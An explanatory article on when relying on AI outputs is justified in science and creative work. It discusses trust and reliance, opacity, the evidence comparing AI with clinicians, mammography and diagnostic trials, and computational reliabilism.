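# When relying on AI outputs is justified, in science and in creative work

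## What is reliance on an AI output, and what could justify it?

Relying on artificial intelligence (AI) means acting, or forming beliefs, on the supposition that its output is good enough for one's purpose. A biologist relies on AI when she plans an experiment around a protein shape that a program predicted, and a shopkeeper relies on it when he prints a leaflet that a chatbot wrote. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers ask when this reliance is justified, drawing on older work about how people depend on experts, instruments and each other. A common answer is that reliance is justified when people are demonstrably not good enough at the task and the AI's outputs are trustworthy. That answer also rests on an assumption about what the task is for, and much of the disagreement about AI in science and in creative work is about that assumption.

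### Reliance, trust and deference

Someone who sets an alarm clock and goes to sleep relies on the clock, even if she isn't certain it will ring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, the philosopher Richard Holton held that relying on an event only requires planning on the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do while having doubts. A person can also rely on something and still check it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI tools for lawyers, cites professional guidance that allows a lawyer to check a tool's output less closely if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on it.

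Trust is reliance plus an expectation of good will or commitment. A person who tells a friend a secret relies on the friend's loyalty as well as her ability to keep quiet. If the friend reveals it, the person can rightly feel betrayed, whereas she can only be disappointed if her alarm clock breaks. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in this way in 1986, and most philosophers of trust have kept some version of the distinction, though they disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Relying on someone's good will does not seem to be enough, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her.

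Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system in this sense. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, compare such systems with lamps and cars, which people call trustworthy only as a figure of speech; a car that will not start has not betrayed its owner. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", which would allow trust in a machine that is an agent. Engineers who study how people use automation define the terms differently. *From Process to Evidence* explains that for them trust is an attitude toward a tool, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. Trust may combine with other attitudes, such as a sense of the risk, to lead a person to use the tool. Many surveys of "trust in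 AI" measure this kind of confidence, which has nothing to do with betrayal. In the sense that matters for the common answer, an output is trustworthy if there is good reason to think it correct or otherwise fit for its purpose, which does not involve good will.

Deference is narrower than reliance. To defer to a source is to adopt its verdict because the source gave it. A patient who believes her wrist is broken because the doctor told her so defers to the doctor. If she sees the break on the X-ray herself, she reaches the same belief without deferring.

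### Answers, products and evaluations

People rely on AI in at least three ways. They believe its answers, for example that two medicines are safe to take together. They use what it produces, such as letters, images or code. They also rely on its evaluations, as when an editor accepts a model's assessment that a manuscript is not worth publishing.

An answer is correct or incorrect, and a person who relies on an incorrect one ends up with a false belief. A product need not be true of anything. The shopkeeper's leaflet has to be clear, attractive and accurate about his opening hours, but he can use it without believing that it is the best leaflet anyone could write. Evaluations are harder to classify, because some can be checked against a later fact, such as whether a loan applicant repaid, while others, such as the verdict that a painting is moving, have no test that everyone accepts.

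The categories overlap, since a chatbot's letter can contain factual statements and its code can contain errors that the user never sees. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) compares AI-generated text to testimony, the reports that people give one another, and cites research in which users took fluent and confident wording as a sign of credibility whether or not the content was accurate. The paper looks for conditions that justify relying on a particular output. This is more demanding than assessing a system's reliability, which is how often it is right on a given kind of task, because a system with an excellent record can still be wrong in a particular case.

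### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the common argument runs as follows.

1. People are not good enough at the task.
2. The AI's outputs are trustworthy.
3. A good output is all that the task is for.
4. So reliance on the AI's outputs is justified.

This argument is a reconstruction. The nearest published version is in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025), which counts some AI systems as authorities because of their "demonstrated reliability" and "epistemic superiority", meaning that they have a good record and are better placed than people to know the answer. Demonstrated reliability corresponds closely to step 2, but epistemic superiority only loosely resembles step 1. A program can be better than competent radiologists, and it can also be better than people at a task where neither gives answers good enough to act on, such as forecasting prices a year ahead.

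Step 1 is true if people cannot do the task at all, make too many errors, or cannot do it at the scale or speed needed. It is less clear what the step contributes. Human inadequacy does not seem necessary for reliance to be acceptable, since an accountant who can add a column of figures does nothing wrong by using a calculator. It is not sufficient either, because people's failure at a task is no evidence that a machine succeeds. It matters mainly because it makes the alternatives to using the machine worse. Where people do badly, a moderately reliable output may be worth having, though it would not be worth having in place of an expert's.

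Step 3 usually goes unstated. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, describe the same assumption about written texts as an "output-oriented account", on which a practice matters only for the quality or usefulness of what it yields, so nothing is lost if a machine produces an equally good text. They argue that people have seldom had to say whether they hold this view because, until recently, getting the text meant having someone write it. A teacher who set an essay could want the students to learn by writing it, or want evidence of what they already knew, and did not have to choose. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who makes a similar point about mathematics. Its various goals used to advance together, so mathematicians could pursue one or two as "convenient proxies for the others" and leave the rest implicit. If they are right,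 people left the premise unstated because it made no practical difference until machines could supply the output alone.

The word "justified" in step 4 can mean that reliance is permitted or that it is required. A person who is stuck on a crossword may ask a chatbot for the answer, but nobody thinks she ought to, however good the chatbot is at crosswords. A doctor, however, chooses treatments for someone else, and Bjerring and Busch hold in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that practitioners would be obliged, other things being equal, to follow an AI system that outperformed them. Steps 1 to 3 make a reasonable case that reliance is permitted. To show that it is required, one needs a further premise, perhaps that a worse answer would harm someone else, and one has to rule out competing obligations, such as respect for a patient who refuses to have AI involved.

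### Opacity

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning people cannot follow how they get from input to output. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* quotes the standard definition, which comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all the elements of it that bear on whether its result is correct or justified. It is essentially opaque to her if she could not know them all because of the kind of creature she is.

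On this definition, opacity depends on who is trying to understand the process. The same program can be opaque to a doctor and less so to the engineer who built it, and a process that no human could follow might be intelligible to another machine. Greif also distinguishes not knowing how a model operates from not knowing what its parts represent in the world. An engineer might trace every calculation in a network that classifies tumours and still not know which features of the tumour the numbers stand for.

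Opacity bears most directly on step 2, because it prevents people from checking an output's reasoning for mistakes, though they can still judge its trustworthiness in other ways. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that scientists may rely on an opaque system if tests have established its reliability in the relevant context and the researchers who ran the tests deserve trust. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, is less comfortable with this, because on a widely held view science depends on trust between people who can take responsibility for their part of the work, and an AI application cannot take that responsibility. Opacity can also matter for step 3. If a task is partly meant to help someone understand why the answer is right, an unexplained answer leaves the task unfinished even if it is correct.

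### The value of the result and the value of the activity

The value of the result is what a finished output is worth, while the value of the activity is what people gain by doing the work themselves. An activity can be valuable even when its result is not kept. In a letter quoted by the Prindle Institute (2026), the novelist Kurt Vonnegut told students to write a six-line rhymed poem, make it as good as they could, show it to nobody, then tear it up and scatter the pieces in separate bins. He assured them that they would by then have had their reward. Because the poem is destroyed, there is no result for an AI system to improve or produce faster.

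Most tasks matter both for their result and for the activity that produces it. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour distinguish three ways in which the making of a text can matter. It can be evidence of something about the writer, as a carefully tailored letter to a professor is evidence of real interest in her work. It can shape the writer, as writing essays shapes students. It can also be part of what the finished thing is, which blurs the line between result and activity because the thing's worth then depends on how it was made. In 2022, for example, buyers who had paid $599 for "hand-signed" copies of a book by Bob Dylan discovered that a machine had signed them. The signatures looked right, but the publisher offered refunds and Dylan apologised, because the buyers wanted copies that he had signed himself.

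Danaher and Nyholm make a related point about jobs in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*. Automation may get the work done but leave workers with less to count as their own achievement. Ordinary users of AI appear to have a similar concern. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 possible uses in nine areas of life. People who worried that automating a task would reduce their personal fulfilment wanted less of it automated. This association, from a survey about imagined scenarios, is evidence that people care about the activity, but it doesn't establish how much that concern should weigh against a better result.

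In science, the most direct challenge to step 3 comes from Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains itself. They would use its answers, but they deny that science is only for producing correct answers, because one of its indispensable aims is lasting, shared human understanding of the world. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, which in effect grants steps 1 and 2, so their objection is to step 3 alone.

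They value understanding partly for its own sake and partly because a society needs it to decide its own course, and both reasons are objections to step 3. But they also value it because people who understand a field can catch the mistakes of the systems they use. That reason is about step 2, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that it would lose force if people found another way to confirm that the systems were reliable and served human ends.

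### Two cases

The first example is a laboratory that wants the structure of a protein. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Nobody can work out the shape just by reading the sequence. Laboratories can measure it with X-rays or electron microscopes, but this is slow and fairly expensive, so whether people are "not good enough" depends on whether they are only thinking or also have instruments and plenty of time. Step 1 looks secure for millions of proteins, but a laboratory might reasonably decide to measure a single important one.

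Step 2 is well supported here, since researchers can compare predicted structures with measured ones. But success on measured proteins may not carry over to unmeasured ones, where predictions are most useful. As for step 3, a chemist designing a drug may need only an accurate shape from the prediction, but a biologist who wants to know why the chain folds as it does will not learn that from the shape.

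Suppose someone has promised to write a poem for a friend's wedding and is thinking of asking a chatbot for it. Step 1 is hard to apply because she may be a poor poet by the standards of a literary magazine but good enough for a room full of relatives. Part of step 2 is easy, because she will notice if the poem gets the couple's names or the story of how they met wrong. The poem's quality is harder to judge, because there is no measured structure to compare it with, and the couple, the guests and a critic might all disagree.

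Step 3 is the most doubtful. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies with 3,935 British participants, who thought worse of people who handed tasks to AI, especially personal ones such as love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Using AI to write computer code drew far less criticism. *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* (Collins) reports that the judgement held even when the writing was of high quality and the user was open about using AI. The studies measured observers' opinions, which can be unfair, but they suggest that many people regard the effort as part of what the writer is giving.

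On the other hand, people have bought greetings cards with printed verses for generations, and few recipients take offence. If a wedding guest just wants a few funny lines to read out before the toast, a good output may be all the task requires. She might instead write the poem herself and ask the chatbot only which of two drafts is better. The same questions then apply to judging the drafts: whether she can do it herself, whether the chatbot's verdict is any guide to what the couple will like, and whether she owed it to her friend to make the choice herself.

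## How can it be shown that people are not good enough at a task?

The first step of the common argument, that people are not good enough at a task, can be true because they cannot do it, make too many errors, or are too slow or too few. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Showing that people cannot do a task requires a record of serious attempts that failed or, better, a known limit that explains the failures. For example, nobody can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers mentally, because human working memory holds too little. The claim must also specify what equipment people may use, since a person could do the same multiplication with paper and enough patience.

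To show that people make too many errors at a task, a researcher has to give a fair sample of practitioners a fair sample of cases and compare their answers with a standard that doesn't depend on their opinion, such as the result of a biopsy. She also has to decide what error rate is acceptable, because 5% may be harmless in sorting holiday photographs but intolerable in matching blood for transfusions. Showing that a machine makes fewer errors is not enough, since doctors who miss one tumour in 1,000 may be good enough even if a program misses only one in 2,000.

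Claims that people are too slow or too few for a task rest on how many cases arrive, how long each takes and how many qualified people can work on them. A serious shortage of people doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lacks ability, and an employer might be able to end it by hiring.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists compared expert judgement with formulas long before modern AI. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, someone judges the information informally, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In the mechanical or statistical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed the early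 comparisons, in which formulas generally predicted better than trained people.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a case at the University of Oregon, where the psychology faculty had rated 111 graduate students on a five-point scale. The admissions committee's assessments of the students had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equation that used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.38. When Dawes replaced the equation's fitted weights with equal ones, the correlation rose to 0.48.

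The comparison was imperfect. Dawes could use the committee's ratings for only 23 of the students, and the committee had already turned away the applicants it thought weakest, which probably made its ratings look less informative than they were. But other studies had similar results. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used personality-test scores to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, and their judgments were checked against a later, fuller diagnosis. Five of the psychologists did better than a formula that weighted the scores equally, and none did better than a formula with fitted weights. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, also generated 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five data sets, choosing only whether each measure counted for or against. On average, these formulas matched or beat the average human judge in all five.

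Dawes's explanation was that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died, expert doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings were practically unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

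Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 comparisons of mechanical and human prediction and concluded that the mechanical method was almost always as good or better. A meta-analysis that Grove published with other colleagues in 2000 found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average across studies of health and behaviour. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while human predictions were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

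The advantage is consistent but modest, and in many of the studies the two methods did about equally well. The findings apply to tasks where someone can put the information into numbers or categories and later check the outcome. They don't show whether either method is good enough. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the Oregon ratings, so even the equal-weight formula would have given poor predictions for many students.

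### How comparisons of AI with experts go wrong

Many comparisons of AI with experts have used weaker evidence than this. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, reviewed studies from 2010 to 2019 that compared image-reading programs with doctors. They found ten registered randomised trials, two with published results, and 81 non-randomised studies. Only nine of the 81 were prospective, meaning the researchers tested the program on new cases as they arrived, and only six took place in a working clinic. The median number of experts per study was four. The reviewers rated 58 of the 81 studies at high risk of bias, yet in 61 of the 81 abstracts, the researchers wrote that AI performed at least as well as clinicians.

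A program for diagnosing childhood cataracts was 98% accurate in an early test without randomisation. In one of the two published trials, a randomised study of 350 children at Chinese eye clinics, its accuracy fell to 87%, while senior consultants reached 99%. Genin and Grote (2021) point out in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* that the trial failed to reproduce the program's apparent advantage over doctors.

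Genin and Grote also explain how a comparison can be unfair to doctors. In a clinic, a doctor can question the patient and read her records, but many studies showed doctors only the image that the program received. Doctors' error rates in these studies are a poor guide to how often they are wrong at work. The choice of outcome can also mislead, since a program that finds more tiny growths in the bowel might prevent cancers or might lead to unnecessary surgery. A comparison can also favour the doctors if they try harder than usual because they are competing with a machine. Genin and Grote discuss this as the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who worked himself to death trying to outdo a steam drill.

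In *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors*, Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2024) advise authors, editors and reviewers because they found that many such claims lack specificity, context and empirical grounding. Someone who hears only that AI beats dermatologists does not know how experienced the dermatologists were, what information they had, or whether they and the program made equally dangerous mistakes. So she can't tell whether the finding applies to the dermatologist she would otherwise see.

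Comparison groups may have grown since 2020. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of algorithms for cancer care, reports an average of 12 clinicians per model. This average is not directly comparable with the earlier median of four, because the groups ranged from one clinician to 109 and a few large groups can raise an average substantially. The review mentions a prospective assessment with clinicians in only one of its 56 studies.

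### A language model and physicians' reasoning

Some of the more recent evidence is stronger. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 models in six experiments. Five used written cases, and the sixth used the records of 76 patients at the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The models date from late 2024, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

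In the emergency experiment, the model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) read each patient's record as it stood at three points in the visit and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing whether the model or a physician had written them. When asked to guess the source, they nearly always said they couldn't tell. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's and each physician's lists contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

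| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission. The study avoids several of the faults that Nagendran and colleagues described, because it used real cases and blinded graders. However, it compared the model with only two doctors, both from one hospital, and the graders gave identical scores only 54% of the time.

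It is harder to say whether the result shows that the doctors are inadequate. They failed to name the right diagnosis at triage in nearly half the cases, but triage is mainly for deciding who needs help first and what to do immediately. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often centre on these matters rather than on diagnostic accuracy. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), said that the task was to give a second opinion from text, without managing a patient in real time. Hospital staff had produced that text. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026) that language models are very good at integrating information that a physician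 has gathered, but not at examining patients or investigating a case. Dawes said something similar about formulas, which combined evidence better than experts did but depended on experts to select it.

The results on the written cases were more mixed than the paper's summary, according to which the model outperformed physicians in all experiments. The model earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups of clinical reasoning, against 28 of 80 for attending physicians. But in the same cases it did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. On six unpublished diagnostic puzzles, which the model could not have memorised, its median score was 97%, against 74% for doctors using conventional resources. With so few cases, the results were compatible with anything from no advantage to an advantage of about 41 percentage points.

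The widest gap was on five cases about what to do next for a patient, where the model's median score was 89% and that of doctors with conventional resources was 34%. The doctors' scores came from an earlier study. Two members of the new team then graded the model's answers with the old marking scheme, according to the preprint, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). In a letter responding to the *Science* paper, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that one cannot cleanly attribute this gap to the model being better. A score of 34% is so low that either the doctors would have managed most of these patients badly, or the marking scheme rewarded things that competent doctors don't usually write down.

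### What the mammography trial compared

Diagnostic tests on stored records cannot show what happens to patients afterwards. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two screening procedures and followed them for two years after a scan. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI program sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, and the program marked suspicious areas for them.

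Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, with about the same rate of false alarms. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan, before the next one is due or within two years. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could easily have arisen by chance, but the researchers could conclude that the AI procedure was not worse by more than the 20% margin they had set in advance.

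The cancers missing from the 73.8% are interval cancers, and many of them were probably not visible on the scan, so radiologists probably overlook fewer than a quarter of breast cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. If those estimates hold for the 93 interval cancers in the standard group, its radiologists overlooked roughly 19 to 28 visible cancers out of 355. The detection rate also rises when screening finds cancers that would not otherwise have come to light during the follow-up. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening than the standard group but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

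The trial gives good evidence of a weakness in double reading, since another procedure found more cancers. But it does not show that people are not good enough at reading mammograms, because radiologists took part in both procedures and no group of women had their scans read by the program alone. The trial also did not test whether radiologists with other help, such as more time for each scan or a third reader, would have found more cancers. Jessie Gommers, the first author, told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still had to read each scan.

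The trial is more directly relevant to the shortage of people. An earlier analysis found that the AI procedure reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. This is a reason to use AI in a screening programme that cannot find two readers for every scan, even if each radiologist is excellent. The reason would be weaker in a country with more than enough radiologists.

### "Nobody has done it" and "nobody can"

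All these studies measured what particular people did with particular training and tools. When Dawes presented his findings, a university vice-president told him that he had used poor judges and that better ones would surely do better. Dawes replied that in 25 years nobody who made this objection had produced the better judges.

His reply is convincing as advice to an admissions office, which has to choose between a formula and the judges it can find, but less convincing as evidence about what people are capable of. Dawes noted that many judges knew little about how test scores and grades are distributed, and that most had never seen research on how well these predict success. They could learn both. In one of the five data sets that he and Corrigan used, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and shade, and the experimenters told them the right answer after every attempt.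 Their estimates correlated at 0.84 with the true values. The feedback may have helped, though the task was also far more predictable than a student's career, and an equal-weight formula still reached 0.97.

Some people in a group can also be good at a task even when the group's average is poor. Dawes describes a study in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average they were right about 74% of the firms, while comparing each firm's assets with its liabilities was right about 80%. Nine of the officers beat that rule. Some of the nine may have been lucky, and testing them on a second set of firms would have shown this. But if a few of a bank's officers beat the rule every time, the bank would have no reason to say that people can't do the job.

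A long record of failure is better evidence that people can't do a task, but it is not proof. Mathematicians failed for more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles succeeded in the 1990s. Relying on AI today is usually justified if nobody available can do the task well. Someone who wants to stop training people for the task also needs to show that training could not make them good enough.

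### Is human inadequacy necessary?

Relying on a machine can be reasonable even when people are competent at the task, as when an accountant uses a calculator for a sum she could do herself. It can also be reasonable when people are more accurate than the machine. Suppose each error in some task costs 100. A person makes an error 5% of the time and her labour costs 40, so the expected cost of giving her the task is 5 + 40 = 45. An AI system makes an error 7% of the time and costs 1 to run, so its expected cost is 7 + 1 = 8, less than a fifth of hers.

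An AI is cheaper than a person when its extra error rate, multiplied by the cost of an error, is less than the labour cost it saves. Here the extra error rate is 2 percentage points and the saving is 39, so the AI is cheaper only if an error costs less than 1,950.

In the cataract trial, patients received a diagnosis in 2.8 minutes on average with the program and 8.5 minutes with a consultant, but the program was wrong about 13% of the time and the consultants about 1%. For a rough comparison, suppose the program costs nothing and frees all 8.5 minutes of the consultant's time. Relying on it would then save 850 minutes of consultant time per 100 patients but add 12 wrong diagnoses, so it would be justified only if a wrong diagnosis did less harm than the loss of about 70 minutes of a consultant's time. For a child who might need eye surgery, that seems very unlikely. In a region with no consultant,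 the alternative would be no diagnosis, and the program might well be worth using.

The calculation assumes that human and AI errors are equally bad and that whoever saves on labour also bears the harm from mistakes. Often neither is true. A company that replaces its staff with a cheaper and slightly less accurate system may keep the savings while its customers suffer from the extra errors. Those customers could reasonably object even if the total cost is lower.

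Someone who costs 40 when a machine costs 1 can be called inadequate, as step 1 requires, if the expense leaves work undone, because she then can't do the work at the scale required. If she can do all the work in time and is merely more expensive, calling her inadequate reduces step 1 to the claim that the machine is cheaper, which can be established without a study of human error.

Low cost can justify acting on an output, but it isn't evidence that the output is correct. A shop might sensibly save money by letting the system in the example label its stock, accepting that about seven labels in 100 will be wrong. The saving doesn't justify being more than 93% confident in any one label.

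## What makes an AI output trustworthy if nobody can follow how it was made?

The second step of the common argument is that the AI's outputs are trustworthy. People who can't follow how a system reached an output can still get good reason to think it correct, either by looking at how often the system has been right on similar tasks or by checking the output itself. For example, a traveller might trust a translation app because it has translated well before, or she might ask a native speaker whether the sentence it gave her is right.

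### Track records and checks

A track record requires cases with known answers. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that developers usually divide such cases into a training set, used to build the model, and a test set, used to measure its accuracy. Suppose the test cases are a random sample of those the model will meet later, and nobody used them to build or choose the model. Then, by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured accuracy is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²), where N is the number of test cases. With 1,000 cases, the probability of an error of five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. Getting the same bound for an error of 2.5 points takes 4,000 cases.

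Collecting test cases can be expensive, especially if doctors have to label each one, and developers can use a test set properly only once. If they adjust the model after seeing the score and test it again on the same cases, the second score will tend to be too high. Developers need about 3,000 test cases with no mistakes to be 95% confident that a model is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases. Even then, the results show how reliable the model is on that kind of task, but not which outputs are wrong.

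People can check an output without any record of how it was made. Checking takes little work when an answer is easier to verify than to find. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given 300-digit number is very hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply two candidates together. Software can likewise check each step of a formal proof. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that opacity doesn't matter to justification where scientists can independently verify the outputs.

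Other checks take as much time or work as doing the task without AI. Someone who measures a protein in the laboratory to confirm its predicted shape no longer needs the prediction, and the only sure check on a weather forecast is to wait. A check can also miss an important error. A lawyer may confirm that a case cited by a chatbot exists without noticing that it doesn't support the chatbot's claim. A second model's agreement is weak evidence if both models learned the same mistake from similar data.

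### The demand for transparency

Many philosophers and computer scientists want people to be able to see how a system reached its output. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán describes this transparency view before offering an alternative. The view holds that a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm's steps led to it, and the person has reason to believe those steps occurred. The program LIME attempts to show this for single predictions by building a simpler model of how a system behaves on similar inputs. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

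This kind of inspection can uncover mistakes that a test would miss. Grote and colleagues describe a program that distinguished wolves from huskies partly by whether there was snow in the background. If the test photographs also showed wolves in snow, the program would score well for the wrong reason.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that the tool producing the explanation is usually opaque too. A heat map that highlights part of a mole may look convincing, but the doctor doesn't know how the tool drew it, so she is still relying on a process she can't follow.

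The objection is less damaging than it looks. A researcher can test an explanatory tool by training a model to use a feature she has chosen and checking whether the tool finds it. If the tool passes enough such tests, Durán and Jongsma should allow her to rely on it without understanding it, because they allow this for diagnostic programs. But the tools have a mixed record. Grote and colleagues cite research in which leading tools were wrong, disagreed with each other, or gave misleading explanations after deliberate manipulation.

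Transparency also isn't enough to make an output trustworthy. An astrologer may follow published rules that anyone can check, but that doesn't make her predictions more accurate.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán's alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. According to Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs. Eyesight in good light is such a process, and people could rely on it long before anyone knew how the eye works.

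In Durán's version, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if it has a propensity to produce true outputs most of the time over an appropriate range of cases, including ones nobody has tried. "True" here means adequate for the purpose at hand. Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so people have to infer it from what Durán calls reliability indicators, which he divides into three types.

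- Technical performance includes accuracy on test data, error handling, the quality of the data and the past success of the methods used.
- Computer-based scientific practice is the use of expert knowledge and accepted theories in building the algorithm.
- The social construction of reliability is the process by which a scientific community debates, tests and replicates the results, and decides how much evidence to require.

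No single indicator is enough, and how much each one matters depends on the algorithm and its use. Durán's main example is a BenevolentAI system that a team led by Richardson used in 2020 to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. The system suggested baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis.

On technical performance, the system used best-first search, which has a good record of finding promising paths through networks of linked facts. On scientific practice, its network connected diseases, genes and drugs according to accepted biology. Baricitinib appeared to act both on proteins that help the virus enter cells and on proteins that carry inflammatory signals, whereas three other candidates acted on only one of the relevant targets. The social part came after Richardson's team published the suggestion, when Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug could weaken the body's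 antiviral defences and expose some patients to other infections. Richardson's team largely accepted this concern, and further laboratory tests supported the original suggestion.

This example supports computational reliabilism less clearly than Durán suggests. Much of the evidence came from scientists debating and testing baricitinib itself, which checked the output. The laboratory tests would have been just as informative if someone had chosen the drug at random. The system's reliability mainly justified spending time and money to test this drug before others.

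The indicators are more useful where accuracy alone would mislead. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used nothing that criminologists know about the causes of crime.

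Someone who prefers to judge by track record alone could reply that the test was too narrow, and that photographs from other places would have exposed the mistake. That may be right, but a person has to know something about crime and photography to see the need for such a test. Background knowledge helps people judge where else a good record is likely to hold.

### Which past cases count?

Every output belongs to many classes of cases, and a system's accuracy can differ between them. Suppose a system has answered 960 of 1,000 medical questions correctly, but only 35 of the 50 that were about children. A parent asking about her son could put the chance of a correct answer at 96% or 70%, depending on which class she uses. The narrower class fits her question better, but with only 50 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. If she narrows the class further, to four-year-olds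 with asthma, there may be no past cases.

Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. Grote and colleagues discuss Stefan Buijsman's proposal that a process needs to be reliable only in circumstances similar to the actual one, as long as the range is wide enough to show that a correct output is no accident. A system's success at unrelated tasks then doesn't count in its favor, but someone still has to decide which similarities matter. People may judge this badly if the system responds to features they don't notice.

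Durán uses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as an example of a system that may be reliable only locally. IBM presented it as a success in the United States, though journalists reported that the company had exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' best judgement. The doctors could have been wrong rather than Watson, but a hospital in Seoul still had little reason to rely on Watson because of its American record.

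### When the inputs or the model change

A test measures accuracy only on the cases collected for it. Grote and colleagues note that many early symptoms of COVID-19 became less useful for prediction as the virus mutated. They also describe programs that learned to classify medical images by using annotations in the margins. Such a program could do well at the hospital that wrote the annotations but badly at one without them.

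Using a model can change the conditions that made it accurate. Durán describes a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate because the care these patients received kept their risk low. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home might have withdrawn that care.

Large language models make it harder to say what a test has covered. Developers train them on so much of the internet that it is hard to find test questions that weren't in the training data, and people use them for so many tasks that there is no definite set of future cases to sample from. A high score on a legal exam is some evidence of how well a model answers legal questions, but a tenant's question about an unusual lease isn't a random draw from the exam's questions, so the score may not show how likely the model is to answer it correctly.

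Even if the world stays the same, the developer may change the model. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases in which a new version gives a different output than the old one did for the same input, and expert users cannot say why. Users learn over time when a system is dependable and when it isn't, but an update can make this knowledge out of date without their noticing.

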